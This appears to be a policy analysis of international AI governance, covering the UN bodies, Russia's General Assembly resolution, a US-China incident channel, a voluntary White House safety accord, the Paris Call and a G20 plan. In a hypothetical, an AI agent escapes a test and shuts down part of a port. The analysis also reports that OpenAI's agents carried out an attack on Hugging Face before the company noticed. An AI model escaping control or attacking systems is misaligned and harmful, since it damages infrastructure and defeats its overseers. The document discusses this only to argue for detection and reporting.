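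China has also welcomed the UN's new bodies. In September 2025 its deputy foreign minister called the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue a significant step forward in global AI governance (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). In July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened a conference and high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, according to Fudan University (2026), and China launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization the same month. The organisation gives China a forum that does not depend on American consent. But it is unlikely to bring the two leading powers under the same rules, because Washington has even less reason to trust a body founded by Beijing than one founded by the UN.

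China has given up little by supporting the UN so far, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can give it orders. A much better test of its support would be whether it would let foreign examiners evaluate an unreleased Chinese model or count the chips in a Chinese data centre. Fu offered neither in the reported remarks. If China offered either, the United States would find it harder to argue that restraint would only help its rival.

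### Russia's resolution

Russia accepts that people must keep control of AI but wants each state to decide how. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that any international dialogue should take place between governments and rest on consensus. A consensus requirement could let a single government block an agreement.

Two months later, in late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved Russia's own draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The committee deals with economic questions and includes every member state. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar were among those voting for it, according to the Russian outlet Nakanune (2026), citing the state news agency TASS.

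Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that the text opposes letting a few countries and corporations monopolise AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. The text excludes military uses. According to the legal news agency RAPSI (2026), its 13 points include respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and it supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

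The Russian reports give only Russia's explanation of the 57 votes against. Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy ambassador, said that Western countries objected above all to the passages on technology sharing and development aid, and accused them of using pretexts to delay important decisions. The opponents may well describe their reasons differently. Many Western governments restrict technology exports to Russia, Belarus and North Korea, so they had an obvious reason to be wary of a text on technology sharing from those sponsors. Hostility to helping poor countries is a less convincing explanation, because the Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution on that subject by consensus. Vedomosti (2026) reports that 140 countries supported it.

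The Russian draft won 58% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. That was enough for the simple majority it needed, but 12 votes short of two-thirds. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, when the same votes would pass it as an ordinary economic resolution, which would be a recommendation.

None of the resolution's reported provisions would keep a dangerous model off the market or limit how anyone trains one. Its sponsors excluded military uses, including nuclear command and autonomous weapons. The vote is more useful as a sign of what many governments would resist. The draft treaty of November 2025 would deny AI chips to countries that do not join, and the proposed consortium would admit only selected scientists to the one laboratory allowed to build advanced AI. A government that voted against monopolisation would probably object to both unless it received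 a real share of the control and the benefits.

### Agreements outside the UN

The Center on International Cooperation sees governments pursuing three approaches at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes, where the other two might eventually meet. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not leading, but nobody had excluded it yet.

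#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The next day the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

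Before the summit, officials had discussed a system for incidents serious enough to affect national security. Its main use would be to keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent from an American company escapes a test and shuts down part of a Chinese port. Chinese officers might think the American military was responsible. If Washington called within the hour to explain and shared the technical details, the officers could stop the agent sooner and would have less reason to retaliate.

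But a government can warn others only about what it knows. During the attack on Hugging Face, the American government could not have warned anyone, because OpenAI had not yet noticed that its own agents were responsible. For the channel to work, companies must therefore be required to detect and report incidents quickly. A bilateral channel also does not oblige either country to warn Australia.

#### The White House accord

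On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

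The accord came after Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax that same month. It suggests that he objects mainly to foreign or compulsory control and will accept outside checks if companies agree to them. An honest auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own controls. If the company carried on anyway, the auditor could resign or go public, but could not stop the training run. Chinese developers are not part of the accord, so it also gives American companies no assurance about their foreign competitors.

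#### The Paris Call and access to markets

Developers' promises in the Paris Call, such as independent evaluation, are also voluntary. Macron's idea of making market access depend on the Call's principles could make those promises binding. A country that adopted it would write the principles into law, and a company that refused an evaluation could no longer sell its model there.

Governments would have much more leverage over AI developers if they adopted common testing standards. Suppose an evaluation costs a developer $1 billion, and the developer earns $500 million a year in each of 20 countries. If one country demands the evaluation, the developer may leave that market. If all 20 demand the same one, leaving would forfeit $10 billion a year, so the developer will probably pay for the evaluation. If they demand 20 different evaluations, the total cost rises to $20 billion, and the developer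 might leave after all.

The condition would be harder to enforce against some models than others. An American company that offers its model over the internet can cut off customers in France at once. A Chinese model with public weights would keep running on any French computer that had already downloaded it. France could fine businesses that used it, but would struggle to find them all. Unless governments deal with this difference, the US government will be able to say that the rule favours China.

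#### Britain's plans for the G20

Miliband said Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil and works by consensus, so any of them could weaken the result.

Britain might still get a useful agreement if it separated measurement standards from safety standards. A measurement standard describes how to test whether a model can, say, break into a hospital's network, while a safety standard specifies what result is unacceptable and what must happen next. Measurement standards could pass as sharing best practices, which Kratsios supports. Safety standards look much more like the global governance he rejects. With a common measurement standard, other governments would know what a dangerous model could do, although the standard would not stop anyone from releasing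 it.

The four arrangements cover different parts of a safety-first policy:

| | Warning of incidents | Independent checks | Power to stop a dangerous system | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China channel** | Between the two governments | None | None | Both leading powers |
| **White House accord** | No announced duty | External auditors | Only the company | Six American companies |
| **Paris Call** | Promised | Promised | Only the developer, unless governments restrict sales | Governments and companies that sign |
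| **G20 plan** | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Both leading powers, if they agree |

A strict safety minimum requires someone outside the company who can refuse permission. Only control over market access comes close, and it applies to the sale of AI systems, not their training.

### Could willing states act alone?

Governments that want a safety-first policy can take many useful steps without Washington and Beijing, even if the AI race continues. They can license the models sold on their territory, make developers liable for damage there, and train examiners who could later work for an international agency. They can also share incident reports and protect their hospitals and power grids.

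Willing states could slow the race only by changing what the two leaders gain from it. In the invented game, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 points for racing was enough to make both leaders hold back.

But suppose the willing states imposed a penalty of 3 points that affected only the United States, because its companies depend on foreign sales and China's open models do not. The United States would hold back and China would race. The chance of a catastrophe would be 5%, compared with 8% if both raced, so the rest of the world would still be safer. The United States would end up with −5 points instead of −3, though, and China with 5. An American government that expected this outcome would do all it could to break up the coalition, for instance by threatening tariffs or withdrawing military protection.

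The Netherlands, which signed the call by heads of government, could in principle put pressure on both the United States and China. It is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and could refuse to sell or service these machines until both countries accepted inspections. So far it has used this power mainly to support the United States, by blocking sales of the best machines to China. ASML also needs American parts, and the chips already in data centres would keep working for years. The Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence, so it would be very unlikely to try this alone and only somewhat more likely to try it with twenty other countries.

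Willing states therefore have more influence over how companies sell AI than over whether they build it. They could still train examiners, agree on tests and build up several years of shared incident reports in case Washington or Beijing changes its mind. If a serious accident persuaded the two governments to accept inspections, these preparations would make the first months go faster.
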